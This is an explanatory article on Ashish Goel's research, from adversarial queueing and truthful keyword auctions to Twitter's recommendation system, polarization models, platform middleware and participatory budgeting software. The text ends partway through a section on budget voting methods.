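# Ashish Goel: from algorithms research to Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team

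## Education and early research on networks, auctions and ranking, 1990 to 2009

Ashish Goel is a professor and chair of Management Science and Engineering at Stanford University, where he designs and analyzes algorithms. He also leads the Crowdsourced Democracy Team, a research group with two civic platforms, one for voting on public budgets and one for online deliberation.

According to an encyclopedia entry, Goel placed first in the 1990 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from IIT Kanpur in 1994, and had Serge Plotkin, a Stanford computer scientist, as his doctoral adviser. Stanford awarded him a doctorate in computer science in 1999, according to Stanford University's *Ashish Goel*. He then taught at the University of Southern California (USC) as an assistant professor until 2002, when he returned to Stanford. His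 honours from those years include a National Science Foundation CAREER award (2002 to 2007), a Sloan fellowship (2004 to 2006) and Stanford's Terman fellowship, according to a longer Stanford University biography, also titled *Ashish Goel*.

His thesis covered how to design networks, route data through them and send the same data to many receivers at once. From 2001 he also published with Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, on DNA self-assembly, in which small tiles of DNA with selectively sticky edges join into a planned shape without anyone placing them. He approached the subject as a computer scientist, asking, for example, how many kinds of tile a square of a given size needs and how fast it forms.

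An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output. It might turn a queue of packets into a sending order, or a list of bids into a ranking and a set of prices. Engineers may test an algorithm on typical cases, while theorists try to prove what it will do on every possible input, including inputs chosen by an opponent, or to construct an input on which it fails. Goel's research on queues proved that an algorithm can fail, and his research on auctions produced one with a guarantee.

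### Unstable queues at low traffic

Data cross a network in packets. Packets that need the same outgoing link wait in a queue, and the switch needs a rule for which one to send next. First-in-first-out (FIFO), a simple and very common rule, sends the packet that reached that queue earliest.

To study such rules in the worst case, Allan Borodin and colleagues proposed adversarial queueing theory, which replaces random traffic with traffic chosen by an adversary. Time runs in steps, and each link carries one packet per step. The adversary decides when and where packets enter and which route each one follows. Over any T consecutive steps, however, it may inject at most r × T packets whose routes use a given link, where r is the injection rate. At r = 0.1, the new packets need at most a tenth of any link's capacity. Koukopoulos, Mavronicolas and Spirakis (2003), in *FIFO is Unstable at Arbitrarily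 Low Rates (Even in Planar Networks)*, define a network as stable if the number of packets in it always stays below some fixed bound. In an unstable network, the adversary can make the queues and delays grow without limit.

Backlogs can grow even though nine-tenths of every link's capacity is idle on average, because the restriction limits when packets enter the network but not when they reach a link further along. An upstream queue can hold packets that entered over a long period and then release them together, flooding a downstream link. The capacity that link left unused in the meantime cannot be saved for later. An adversary can use each flood to delay the next group of packets for longer, so the queues alternately fill and empty, growing larger each time they fill.

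*Universal Stability Results for Low Rate Adversaries in Packet Switched Networks* (Echagüe, Cholvi and Fernández, 2003) traces how researchers first proved FIFO unstable at traffic rates of at least 0.85, then lowered the figure to 0.8357, 0.749 and 0.5. It was still quite possible that FIFO would prove stable below some rate. Classical queueing theory gave some reason to hope so. As Koukopoulos and colleagues recount, Maury Bramson had shown that FIFO is stable at every rate below 1 when packets arrive at random and crossing times follow an exponential distribution. Some other rules, such as giving priority to the packet with the farthest to go, are stable in every network even against the adversary.

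In a USC technical report of November 2002 and a conference paper of 2003, Rajat Bhattacharjee and Goel proved that for any positive injection rate, however small, some network and pattern of injections make FIFO unstable. This answered a question that Borodin and colleagues had asked when they introduced the model. Koukopoulos and colleagues independently reached a similar result at about the same time, but neither result implies the other. Koukopoulos and colleagues used a planar network, which can be drawn flat with no links crossing, but allowed packets to travel the same link repeatedly. Bhattacharjee and Goel's network is far from planar, though its packets never repeat a link.

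The theorem shows that there is no single load below which an engineer could use FIFO in any network without looking at its shape. *Instability of FIFO at arbitrarily low rates in the adversarial queueing model* (2005), the journal version, which Zvi Lotker joined, gives an unstable network for each rate r, with a size that grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. If no packet crosses more than H links, however, FIFO is stable at any rate below 1/(H − 1), a bound that Echagüe and colleagues extend to a wider class of rules. Instability at a rate of 0.01 therefore needs routes of at least 101 links, many more than Internet traffic usually crosses, so the theorem does not mean that an ordinary network will become unstable at one per cent load.

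### The truthful keyword auction

An auction also has to work when bidders act in their own interest. Search engines sell the advertising slots beside their results by auction, and an advertiser usually pays only when a user clicks. In the mid-2000s there were two main ways to rank the bids. Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo had bought in 2003, ranked advertisers by their bid per click, while Google ranked them by the bid multiplied by the estimated click rate. Both charged a "next price", the smallest bid that would have kept the advertiser in the same position.

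This resembles the textbook second-price auction for a single item, in which nobody gains by bidding anything other than their true value. With several slots, however, an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less. Suppose there are two slots, with click rates of 0.10 and 0.05 for whoever occupies them, and three advertisers who value a click at 10, 8 and 2. If all three bid their true values, the first advertiser gets the top slot and pays 8 per click, for an expected profit of 0.10 × (10 − 8) = 0.20 each time the page appears. If that advertiser bids 3 instead, it gets the second slot, pays 2 per click and earns 0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.40, twice as much.

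Aggarwal, Goel and Motwani (2006), in *Truthful Auctions for Pricing Search Keywords*, left the search engine's ranking as it was and looked for prices that would make the auction truthful. A truthful mechanism is a rule for an auction or vote under which nobody gains by misreporting what they want. Number the advertisers by rank, let K be the number of slots, and write CTR(i, j) for the click rate of advertiser i in slot j, with a rate of zero below the last slot. Each advertiser has a bid b and a weight w, and the ranking follows w × b. Setting every weight to 1 gives Overture's ranking, and using click rates as weights gives Google's. The price per click for advertiser i is then

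p(i) = sum over j from i to K of [CTR(i, j) − CTR(i, j+1)] / CTR(i, i) × [w(j+1) / w(i)] × b(j+1)

The formula prices an advertiser's clicks in layers. The advertiser pays what the next slot down would have cost for the clicks that slot would have brought anyway, and pays the minimum bid needed to hold the higher slot only for the additional clicks. This is called the laddered auction because the price in each slot builds on the price in the one below.

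In the example, all weights can be 1. The top slot brings 0.05 extra clicks at a price of 8, and 0.05 clicks that the second slot would have brought at a price of 2. The total is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 for 0.10 clicks, or 5 per click. The first advertiser's choices under the two rules, if the others bid honestly, look like this:

| Pricing rule | Slot taken | Price per click | Expected profit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
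| Next-price | Top, by honest bidding | 8 | 0.20 |
| Next-price | Second, by bidding low | 2 | 0.40 |
| Laddered | Top, by honest bidding | 5 | 0.50 |
| Laddered | Second, by bidding low | 2 | 0.40 |

The second advertiser has no reason to cheat either. It earns 0.05 × (8 − 2) = 0.30 by bidding honestly. If it outbid the first advertiser, it would pay 6 per click for the top slot and earn 0.20.

Aggarwal and colleagues also proved that no other truthful prices fit the same ranking. An advertiser whose value is just above the bid needed for the higher slot must prefer that slot, which sets a maximum for the extra charge. An advertiser whose value is just below that bid must prefer the lower slot, which sets a minimum. The maximum and minimum are equal, so only one price is possible.

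Economists already had a general truthful method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the allocation with the greatest total value and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others. With suitable weights, it gives the same result as the laddered auction when click rates are separable, meaning that each rate is a factor for the advertiser multiplied by a factor for the slot. Otherwise the results can differ. In the paper's example, one advertiser gets a click rate of 0.8 in either slot, and a rival gets 0.15 in the first and 0.10 in the second. Unweighted VCG always puts the rival in the first slot, whatever the two bid, because only the rival gets more clicks there, and the other advertiser would be unlikely to accept this after bidding more.

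On the same honest bids, the laddered auction earns the search engine less than the next-price auction. In the example above, revenue per page view falls from 0.90 to 0.60. But advertisers do not bid honestly under next-price rules, so the fair comparison is with an equilibrium, a set of bids that no single advertiser wants to change. For separable click rates, Aggarwal and colleagues constructed a next-price equilibrium with exactly the laddered auction's revenue. In the example, the second advertiser bids 5 instead of 8, which lowers the top price to 5 and revenue to 0.60.

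This only partly answers the objection, because the next-price auction also has other equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, the laddered auction earns 54, while next-price equilibria earn anything from 37 to 55 depending on who adjusts their bid first. The laddered auction therefore makes revenue more predictable for the seller and bidding simpler for advertisers, who need to know only what a click is worth to them. The guarantee requires the search engine to know the click rates and to fix the number of slots in advance, and the model ignores advertising budgets.

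In 2018 the paper shared the Test of Time Award of SIGecom, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on economics and computation. Its influence on practice is harder to establish. Three years after it appeared, Goel and Munagala (2009), in *Hybrid Keyword Search Auctions*, still described the next-price auction as immensely popular. (Goel's later work on Twitter's advertising auction belongs to a different setting.)

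The 2009 paper addresses one of those conditions, that the seller knows the click rates. The seller's estimate may be poor for a rare search term. Goel and Munagala proposed an auction in which an advertiser can submit two bids, one per click and one per impression (each time the advertisement appears). The search engine multiplies the per-click bid by its estimate of the click rate, then ranks the advertiser by the larger of that product and the per-impression bid.

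Suppose a click is worth 10 to an advertiser who is sure that 5 per cent of viewers will click, but the search engine expects only 1 per cent to. The search engine values a per-click bid of 10 at 0.10 per impression, so the advertiser loses to a rival whose bid is worth 0.30. To win with a per-click bid, the advertiser would have to offer more than 30. If it bids 0.50 per impression instead, it wins and pays 0.30, and the search engine uses the resulting clicks to correct its estimate.

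For a single slot, the hybrid auction is truthful if advertisers care only about expected profit in the current round. Under further assumptions about how the search engine forms its estimates, the paper shows that using hybrid instead of per-click bidding can reduce the seller's revenue by at most about 37 per cent, while per-click bidding can lose almost all the revenue that hybrid bidding would bring on obscure keywords. The paper won the best paper award at the 2009 World Wide Web conference.

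Ashish Goel, who worked on search advertising, should not be confused with Sharad Goel, who worked at Yahoo Labs before joining the same Stanford department, according to Stanford HAI's *Sharad Goel*, and who now teaches at Harvard. Stanford's biographies of Ashish Goel list no job at Yahoo, and on his own page, *Ashish Goel*, he names only Twitter, Teapot and Stripe as places where he spent time in industry. The funders of the hybrid auction paper include Google, Microsoft and Cisco, but not Yahoo.

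### Reputation, ranking and recommendation

Online marketplaces and file-sharing networks rank sellers, files or users by what other users report, and some of those users gain by lying. Goel's publication list at Stanford University includes several papers on this problem from 2003 on, including a 2005 paper with Bhattacharjee on ballot-stuffing in reputation systems like eBay's, where a seller can stage sham sales to collect good ratings.

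Counting endorsements equally invites fraud, because one person can create a thousand accounts. A better method gives more weight to endorsements from people with good reputations. This definition of reputation is circular, but it has a solution, which mathematicians call an eigenvector. Google's PageRank made the approach famous for web pages. In one picture of the method, a walker moves from account to account along endorsements and, with a small probability at each step, restarts at a random account. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

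Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2004) addressed a weakness of this method in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion*. If two accounts endorse only each other, a walker that reaches either one moves back and forth between them until the next restart. With a restart probability of 0.15, each arrival leads to an average of nearly seven visits to the pair, whereas an honest account passes the walker on after one. The pair can therefore raise its scores without any new endorsements from outside. More frequent restarts reduce this effect but also discard information from long chains of endorsements. A closed group's scores rise as restarts become rarer, and this sensitivity can help distinguish colluders from accounts that others really trust.

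A better ranking formula makes cheating harder, but users need an incentive to repair the damage. A site could pay a share of its revenue to users who recommend an item early, if others later like it, and take money from those who recommend items that disappoint. If a restaurant owner then pushed a bad restaurant up the list, anyone who noticed could profit by marking it down. The first person to recommend a good restaurant stuck at the bottom could also profit. Goel developed this approach with Bhattacharjee in *Algorithms and Incentives for Robust Ranking* (2007), and applied it to social networks with Bhattacharjee and Kostas Kollias in *An Incentive-Based Architecture for Social Recommendations* (2009).

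The approach works only if enough users notice errors and care about the reward, and if the manipulator is not too rich. If the restaurant's extra customers bring in more than the owner loses on false recommendations, the owner may treat the loss as an advertising cost and keep making them. Setting the rewards is therefore much like setting the prices in the keyword auction, except that the site's operators often cannot know how much a false recommendation is worth to the person making it.

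## Work at Twitter and research on how platforms shape opinion, 2009 to 2021

Goel began working with Twitter in July 2009, when the company was three years old, growing quickly and without a settled way to make money. According to Stanford University, he was a research fellow and technical advisor at Twitter until August 2014. An encyclopedia entry gives only 2009 to 2010 and says he designed all of Twitter's early personalization products. The shorter period may cover his most intensive work, but a 2013 paper on the company's recommendations still lists Twitter as his affiliation.

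The word "all" also looks too strong, because Goel's own account on a Stanford University web page names Dick Costolo, Anamitra Banerji and Utkarsh Srivastava as colleagues on advertising, and five others, including Pankaj Gupta and Abdur Chowdhury, on recommendations. He could have taken a similar position at Facebook, which had better infrastructure and more engineers but had already made much progress on both problems. He says his years at Twitter gave him better research questions and the confidence to take on large problems, including tools for democracy. He later worked at Teapot, which the payments firm Stripe acquired, and at Stripe.

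### Promoted tweets and resonance

In late 2009, Twitter's chief executive, Evan Williams, was still considering display advertising, data licensing and paid business accounts. Costolo, the chief operating officer, wanted advertising. Over four months in early 2010, Costolo worked with Banerji and Goel to refine the promoted tweet, according to Arab News' *How freewheeling Twitter became a money-spinning juggernaut* (2013). A promoted tweet looked like any other tweet, but an advertiser paid for it to appear at the top of search results and users' streams. Twitter began a trial with five brands that April.

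Search engines judge an advertisement largely by its clicks, as in the keyword auction Goel had analyzed in 2006. Twitter users can also share a tweet or reply to it, and Goel coined the term "resonance" for a measure of such responses. Twitter could see in real time which paid tweets were popular and make them more prominent. Arab News gives no formula, so it is unclear how much each kind of response counted or whether angry and friendly replies counted equally.

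In a 2011 talk to auction researchers, summarized in the blog post *Two hats from Twitter* (2011), Goel said that promotions should fit what users expect of Twitter and have effects beyond the first viewing. Users may retweet a promoted tweet, and anyone who follows a promoted account will see its later posts. This makes pricing harder, because the company has to estimate both a user's current interest and a promotion's later effects from a short window of data.

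### How Who To Follow chose accounts

Twitter's users had to find accounts to follow by themselves until the summer of 2010, when the company launched a recommendation service called Who To Follow. Three engineers had started building it that spring. Gupta, Goel and colleagues describe its design in *WTF* (2013).

The service works on the follower graph, in which each account is a point and each follow is a one-way link. By August 2012, active users alone accounted for more than 20 billion links. The team kept the whole graph in the memory of a single server and ran copies on other servers to share the load. Dividing the graph between machines would have been slower to build and to run, because an account like Barack Obama's, with 28 million followers, would have links in every part. A server with 72 gigabytes of memory could hold about eight billion links at eight bytes each. The team estimated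 it had two to three years before the graph outgrew the hardware, and accepted the design as a stopgap.

The program finds candidates for a user by taking a random walk along follow links, as in PageRank, except that every restart returns to that user's account instead of a random one. The number of visits to each account estimates its personalized PageRank, a score of how relevant the account is to the user. The 500 or so accounts with the highest scores form the user's "circle of trust".

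The program then uses an adaptation of SALSA, a method for ranking web pages. It puts the circle on one side and the accounts its members follow on the other, and passes scores back and forth between them. Suppose the circle has three members with a score of 1/3 each. A follows X and Y, B follows only X, and C follows Y and Z. Each member divides its score equally among the accounts it follows, so X receives 1/2, Y 1/3 and Z 1/6. Those accounts then divide their scores equally among their followers in the circle, which gives A 5/12, C 4/12 and B 3/12. A scores highest because it follows an account in common with each of the others. After several rounds, the program recommends the top accounts on the followed side and treats the top members of the circle as the accounts most similar to the user.

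Gupta and colleagues say they are not certain why this works. They suggest that people tend to follow the accounts that similar people follow, and that people are similar if they follow the same accounts, so the problem is circular and a circular method suits it. The standard version in production blended the results of about 20 algorithms.

An earlier test gives some idea of how well such methods predict whom users will follow. In *Fast Incremental and Personalized PageRank*, Bahmani, Chowdhury and Goel (2010) selected 100 Twitter users who followed 20 to 30 accounts and increased that number by at least half over five weeks. Each method used the older data to list 100 predictions per user. On average, users went on to follow 6.29 of the accounts on SALSA's list, 5.07 of those on personalized PageRank's, and 0.25 of those on the list from HITS, an older web-ranking method. These users had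 not seen the lists, so the test did not measure the effect of a recommendation. Twitter measured that by comparing algorithms on live users. It counted how often people accepted a suggestion and how much they engaged with the account afterwards, since a follow that leads to no further interest is worth little.

*The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter* (Goel, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) attributes more than one-eighth of all new connections directly to the service, at a time when Twitter had over 240 million active users. Users would presumably have made some of those connections anyway, so the service added fewer than that share implies. The paper also describes the service as a foundation for Twitter's promoted products, which brought in a substantial majority of revenue (projected at close to $1 billion a year), but gives no estimate of how much of that money depended on the service. The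 project was a finalist for the 2014 Edelman award of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

### Updating PageRank one link at a time

Every new follow can change the PageRank scores. Recomputing them from scratch after each new link with the standard method takes total work that grows with the square of the number of links, which is impractical for a network of Twitter's size. Bahmani and colleagues instead store a few short random walks from every account, each ending at its first restart, and repair only the walks that a new link affects.

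Most walks need no repair. If an account that follows 99 others adds one more, a stored walk changes only if it passes through that account and would now take the new link, which has a probability of 1/100 per visit. Let n be the number of accounts, R the number of stored walks per account and ε the chance of a restart at each step. If the links arrive in random order, the expected work for link number t is at most

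nR / (tε²)

and the total over m links is at most (nR/ε²) × ln m. Because each link costs less than the one before, the total grows only with the logarithm of m. Take 100 million accounts, ten walks from each and a restart chance of 0.2. The billionth link then costs at most 25 steps on average, while drawing all the walks again would take about 5 billion.

The stored walks also speed up personalized scores. In an example with 100 million accounts, finding one user's 100 most relevant accounts takes a walk of about 63,200 steps, each of which would ordinarily need a database query. Joining stored walks together reduces this to about 2,000 queries. This bound assumes that a user's scores fall off in a regular pattern called a power law, which fitted a sample of 100 Twitter users well. The random-order assumption also held up over 4.63 million new links. A quantity that the proof takes to be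 1 came out at 0.81, so updates would take slightly less computation than predicted. Someone who deliberately chose the order of links could still make late updates take a lot of computation.

The paper, which appeared at a database conference in 2011, is one of three from this period that Goel says he is immensely proud of. Who To Follow, however, drew each walk from scratch on a daily snapshot of the graph, according to Gupta and colleagues. Because the whole graph was in memory, storing walks would not have saved any database queries, and fresh walks let engineers change the settings for each use.

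### When averaging does not polarize

A service that suggests accounts similar to those a person already follows may narrow what that person sees. Many writers had argued that homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, drives opinions apart, and that personalized websites worsen this division. Dandekar, Goel and Lee tested the argument with a mathematical model in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), and published the work in a journal the next year.

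Dandekar and colleagues began with a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and at every step replaces it with a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours'. The researchers measured disagreement by squaring the difference of opinion across each tie, multiplying it by the strength of the tie and adding up the results. They defined a process as polarizing if this total is higher at the end than at the start. They proved that averaging never raises this total, however strongly like-minded people cluster together.

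They then added biased assimilation, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes. In experiments published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had shown people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides came away more extreme. In the model, a person with opinion x updates it to

[w·x + x^b·s] / [w + x^b·s + (1 − x)^b·(d − s)]

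Here w is the weight the person gives their own opinion, s is the weighted sum of the neighbours' opinions, d is the neighbours' total weight and b is the strength of the bias. When b is 0, the formula gives DeGroot's average.

Suppose someone with an opinion of 0.8 has two neighbours whose opinions average 0.5, and all the weights are 1, so s = 1 and d = 2. Without bias, the person's new opinion is 1.8/3 = 0.60. With b = 1, it is 1.6/2 = 0.80, which is unchanged. With b = 2, it is 1.44/1.68, or about 0.86, so neighbours with evenly balanced opinions have made this person more extreme.

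The paper's network model has two equal groups whose opinions start on opposite sides of the midpoint. People have more ties within their group than across groups, and h is the ratio between the two. If the bias parameter b is at least 1, the groups end at 0 and 1 even when h is barely above 1. If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), they settle at a lasting disagreement short of the extremes. If b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone converges on 0.5. When people have three times as many ties inside their group as outside it, the boundary between agreement and lasting disagreement is b = 0.5. In this model, homophily cannot polarize people who have no bias, but it can keep moderately biased people from a consensus they might reach in a more mixed network.

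The paper also examines three simplified recommendation algorithms. Users own red and blue books, which stand for two sides of an issue. An unbiased user accepts either colour equally often. A biased user whose books are 60 per cent red accepts 60 per cent of the red books on offer and 40 per cent of the blue. An algorithm is polarizing if the user's majority colour makes up a larger share of the accepted books than of the existing collection.

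SimplePPR runs many short random walks from the user and recommends the book they reach most often. SimpleSALSA runs one such walk and recommends whatever book it reaches. SimpleICF picks one of the user's books at random and recommends the most similar other book. For a user with 60 per cent red books, the model's assumptions give these shares of red among accepted recommendations (taking the variance of red shares across users to be 0.05):

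| Algorithm | Unbiased user | Biased user |
|---|---:|---:|
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleSALSA | 52% | 62% |
| SimpleICF | 60% | 69% |

SimplePPR polarizes everyone because it always chooses the most frequent result, so even a small majority decides the outcome every time. The other two polarize only biased users. Who To Follow used SALSA, but it suggested the accounts with the highest scores. In that respect it was closer to SimplePPR than to SimpleSALSA, which uses a random draw, so the SimpleSALSA result is little reassurance about Who To Follow.

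These results are theorems about a model, and they depend heavily on several of its assumptions. In the two-group result, everyone has the same bias, members of each group start with the same opinion, and ties never change. The measure of disagreement also counts only differences between people who share a tie, so two hostile camps with hardly any contact can score low. Dandekar and colleagues discuss this problem, show that some of their results hold under other measures, and propose experiments with human subjects as a next step.

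Later theory makes the finding about homophily look less general. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, also describes models in which homophily leads to polarization because people move away from views unlike their own. In a 2023 model it covers, people form and drop ties as their opinions change. If opinions converge slowly enough, the network can split into two nearly isolated groups, with agreement inside each. Whether ties between like-minded people are enough to cause polarization thus depends on how people react to disagreement and whether they can drop ties.

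The evidence from Twitter concerns the structure of its network, not its users' opinions. After Twitter launched its recommendations in July 2010, accounts at every level of popularity benefited, but those that were already popular grew disproportionately faster. New links also became more likely to connect accounts that had a contact in common. People worried about homophily would expect such tighter clusters, but in the 2013 model the clusters' effect on opinions depends on the bias parameter b, which link data do not measure.

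### Middleware

Goel has written on a Stanford University web page that content filtering is among the basic parts of the Internet that are "misarchitected". In January 2020 a Stanford programme on democracy and the Internet convened a working group on the power of the large platforms, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. Goel was a member, along with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman, Roberta Katz, Doug Melamed and Marietje Schaake.

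Fukuyama, Richman and Goel (2020) set out the group's idea in *How to Save Democracy From Technology*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They think the platforms' political power is more dangerous than their economic power, and compare that political power to a loaded weapon on a table. The present owners may never use it, but a later owner could quietly change what hundreds of millions of people see. They doubt the usual remedies because Americans would not agree on a regulator of content, one piece of a broken-up Facebook would probably grow to replace the original, and the records that matter most are hard to move to a rival. They add that privacy law comes too late because the platforms already hold the data.

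They propose "middleware", software from independent firms that sits on top of a platform and filters its content for users who choose it. A user might pick a provider run by a journalism school, which would rate news stories for reliability, and the platform would arrange that user's feed accordingly. Middleware could do as little as add labels such as "unverified" or as much as take over the ranking, and they favour something in between. They expect that Congress would have to make platforms open their systems to such firms, and that government would have to oversee the sharing of advertising revenue.

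Privacy is the hardest objection to middleware, because users can hand their own data to a provider, but their feeds are full of other people's posts. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supports middleware but finds no convincing answer to this problem. Fukuyama proposed that providers should not see what friends share privately. Keller points out that they might then miss content from over 80 per cent of Facebook's users, and could hardly compete with Facebook's own filter. Letting providers see this content would repeat the arrangement behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which an outside company obtained data about users' friends.

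Cost is a problem too. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators, and no small firm can match that. Keller suggests a shared database of basic facts, such as translations and the meaning of slang, so that each provider pays only for its own judgments. But facts and judgments are hard to separate, and a shared database could spread the big platforms' assessments to every provider. An earlier scheme for third-party filters, the Internet Content Rating Association, failed in the early 2000s because no filterers joined, though it had offered them no way to earn money. In 2021 Fukuyama cited one working example, NewsGuard, which rated more than 6,000 news sources. He conceded in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that demand might be too weak without rules to make the business profitable.

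Other critics feared echo chambers, since people drawn to conspiracy theories could choose filters that show them more. The 2020 essay replies that they can already do this. When Facebook and Twitter restricted followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, many moved to less regulated message boards. The essay argues that extremists do the most damage when a dominant platform gives them a mainstream audience. Fukuyama has also said that the aim is to reduce the platforms' power, not to rid political debate of falsehoods.

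This reply is reasonable about committed extremists but, judging by Goel's own model, weaker about everyone else. In the model, people with a moderate bias of b = 0.5 reach consensus when they have twice as many ties inside their group as outside, but not when they have four times as many. If self-chosen filters had the same effect as extra like-minded ties, ordinary users could drift into lasting disagreement without visiting a fringe site.

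Parts of the idea now exist. Bluesky, a social network that began as a project of Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, lets users choose among ranking algorithms, and a non-profit project called Gobo lets them sort posts from several networks in one place. On the older platforms, outside tools still depend on the owner for access. Block Party, an anti-harassment tool for Twitter, went on indefinite hiatus after the company, by then called X, began charging for the connection the tool relied on. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, argues that regulators must guarantee such access and bar platforms from offering their own ranking algorithms, since a free market in middleware could end up dominated by a few firms.

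## The Crowdsourced Democracy Team and participatory budgeting, 2011 to 2024

Twitter gave Goel the confidence to work on large problems, and he chose to work on how democracies make decisions. In *Why social choice*, a statement on his research, he writes that major democracies' inability to decide well and hold deliberative conversations is one of the biggest problems facing the world. Social choice is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. He argues that because industry has very little presence in this area, academics should build and deploy systems as well as do theory. *Crowdsourced Democracy*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's description of the project, says that YouTube competes with Hollywood and Twitter supplements the news media, but Washington has no online counterpart for making decisions at large scale.

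Goel began changing fields while he was still advising Twitter. Widescope, a 2011 website, invited the public to tackle the federal budget deficit. Its successors came from Goel's research group, the Stanford Crowdsourced Democracy Team, whose stated mission is to scale up "collaboration and decision-making". Two early members of the team, David Lee and Sukolsak Sakshuwong, had a grant for 2013 and 2014 to develop Widescope and a related project, according to the Brown Institute's *Widescope and Synapp*.

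### Ranking more ideas than anyone can read

A city that asks its residents for budget proposals may receive thousands, more than any voter will read. *Triadic Consensus* (Goel and Lee, 2012) proposed a way to choose one without requiring anyone to read them all. Every participant submits a proposal. A program draws three participants at random, and each votes for one of the other two's proposals. If one proposal gets two votes, copies of it replace the two losers. The program repeats this until a single proposal remains.

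The method's guarantee holds when proposals lie along a line, say from the lowest spending to the highest, and people prefer those closer to their own. The middle one of any three then gets two votes, so extreme proposals gradually disappear. The winner is close to the median proposal, which would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. With 10,000 participants, each would make about 177 comparisons on average, and the winner would be within 50 places of the median with 95 per cent probability. Goel and Lee conjectured that about 13 comparisons each would be enough.

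Participants could still try to cheat. Suppose four people stand at positions 0, 5, 6 and 7, and the program draws 0, 5 and 7. If all three vote honestly, 5 wins. But if participant 7 votes for 0, each position gets one vote, and the program discards all three because of the tie. That leaves 6, which participant 7 prefers to 5. Participant 5 can prevent this by voting for 0 instead of 7, because the trick would then make 0 the winner. If participant 7 votes honestly, 5 still wins with the other two votes. Goel and Lee proved that, under an assumption about how satisfaction falls with distance, this defensive voting is an equilibrium and gives each proposal the same chance of winning as honest voting.

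Few real policy questions have options that can be ordered along a line. In *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014), Lee, Goel, the democracy researcher Tanja Aitamurto and Hélène Landemore of Yale used a method that doesn't require such an ordering. It approximates the Borda count, which gives an idea a point each time a participant ranks it above another idea. An exact count requires every participant to rank every idea, so they had a program repeatedly pick a random participant and two random ideas, and credit the idea that the participant prefers. As in an opinion poll, a sample of comparisons is enough to estimate each idea's score.

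For m ideas, a tolerated error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the total number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

(m / ε²) × ln(m / δ)

The participants share this work. If there are as many participants as ideas, each person makes a number of comparisons proportional to ln(m/δ)/ε². With δ at 0.05, going from a thousand ideas and participants to a million therefore raises each person's share by only about 70 per cent. Someone comparing every idea on the list would need about a thousand times as long for a million ideas as for a thousand.

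The data came from a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law, in which 308 participants ranked ideas on 41 topics. The researchers replayed the 72,003 resulting comparisons in random order to see how quickly the scores settled. From the trend, they calculated that 1,000 participants could rank 100 ideas with an error of 0.05 by making 19 comparisons each, or with an error of 0.1 by making 8 each. This is a long extrapolation, because no topic had more than 15 ideas. On 38 of the topics, one idea beat every other head to head, so circular majorities were rare, although they are also less likely in short lists. Star ratings did worse, with participants giving an idea one star 41 per cent of the time after a one-star rating, against 22 per cent after a five-star rating.

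### From one Chicago ward to other cities

Participatory budgeting, a process in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s. It reached the United States in 2009 through Chicago's 49th ward. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) dates the team's software for the ward to 2012. Gilman's *Participatory Budgeting Platform* describes a Widescope simulation in which residents could practise dividing the ward's $1 million, so the software may have started as a rehearsal tool.

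Official digital voting followed in April 2014. Woodard (2014) reported in *49th Ward Budgeting Elections Website Built by Stanford Team* that Aitamurto had met the ward's alderman, Joe Moore, at a conference in France, and that Sakshuwong coded the whole site. Residents voted on the team's laptops in the ward office, where staff could check their identities. The digital ballot had maps that the paper ballot lacked, including one showing which roads a given share of the budget would resurface. According to the Brown Institute's *Participatory Democracy Trial*, this was the first digital voting in an American participatory budget.

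Soon afterwards Goel demonstrated the tool at a White House conference. The team's news page names Betsy Vandercook, Moore's chief of staff, as the other speaker, while the Brown Institute's *Brown goes to Washington* names Aitamurto. Both accounts may be right. The White House's *Promoting Innovation in Civic Engagement* also says Vandercook demonstrated the tool with Goel, and the Brown Institute mentions an endorsement from the team's Chicago partners.

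Officials from Vallejo, California, expressed interest at the conference, and the city used the platform that autumn. Nearly a quarter of its 3,744 voters chose the digital ballot over paper, according to the Brown Institute's *Stanford Magic Grant Team Earns City Recognition* (2014). The software counted the votes automatically and showed each voter the projects in a different random order. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and five New York City council districts held votes on the platform in March 2015, and Seattle did in 2017.

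The team supplied free, open-source software and hosted the ballots at no charge. Each city chose the projects, the voting method, the languages and the rules on who could vote. It also recruited the voters and implemented the results. If a city agreed, the team added an unofficial research ballot after the official one.

By 2016 the team had worked with 20 cities. Stanford Engineering's *How do you give voters a greater voice in their local governments?* later reported 120 elections, which allocated about $75 million. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) reported more than 150 processes since 2014. Cambridge still uses the platform and held its twelfth vote there from 5 to 15 March 2026, with $1 million to spend and a minimum voting age of about 12 (City of Cambridge, 2026).

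### Counting votes dollar by dollar

Most American participatory budgets use K-approval voting, in which each voter may select up to K projects, whatever they cost. The city funds the projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Goel and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with a budget of $300, one vote per person, and projects A, B and C costing $300, $200 and $100. Suppose everyone likes A best but would rather have B and C together than A alone. All of them may well vote for A, because they cannot vote for both B and C.

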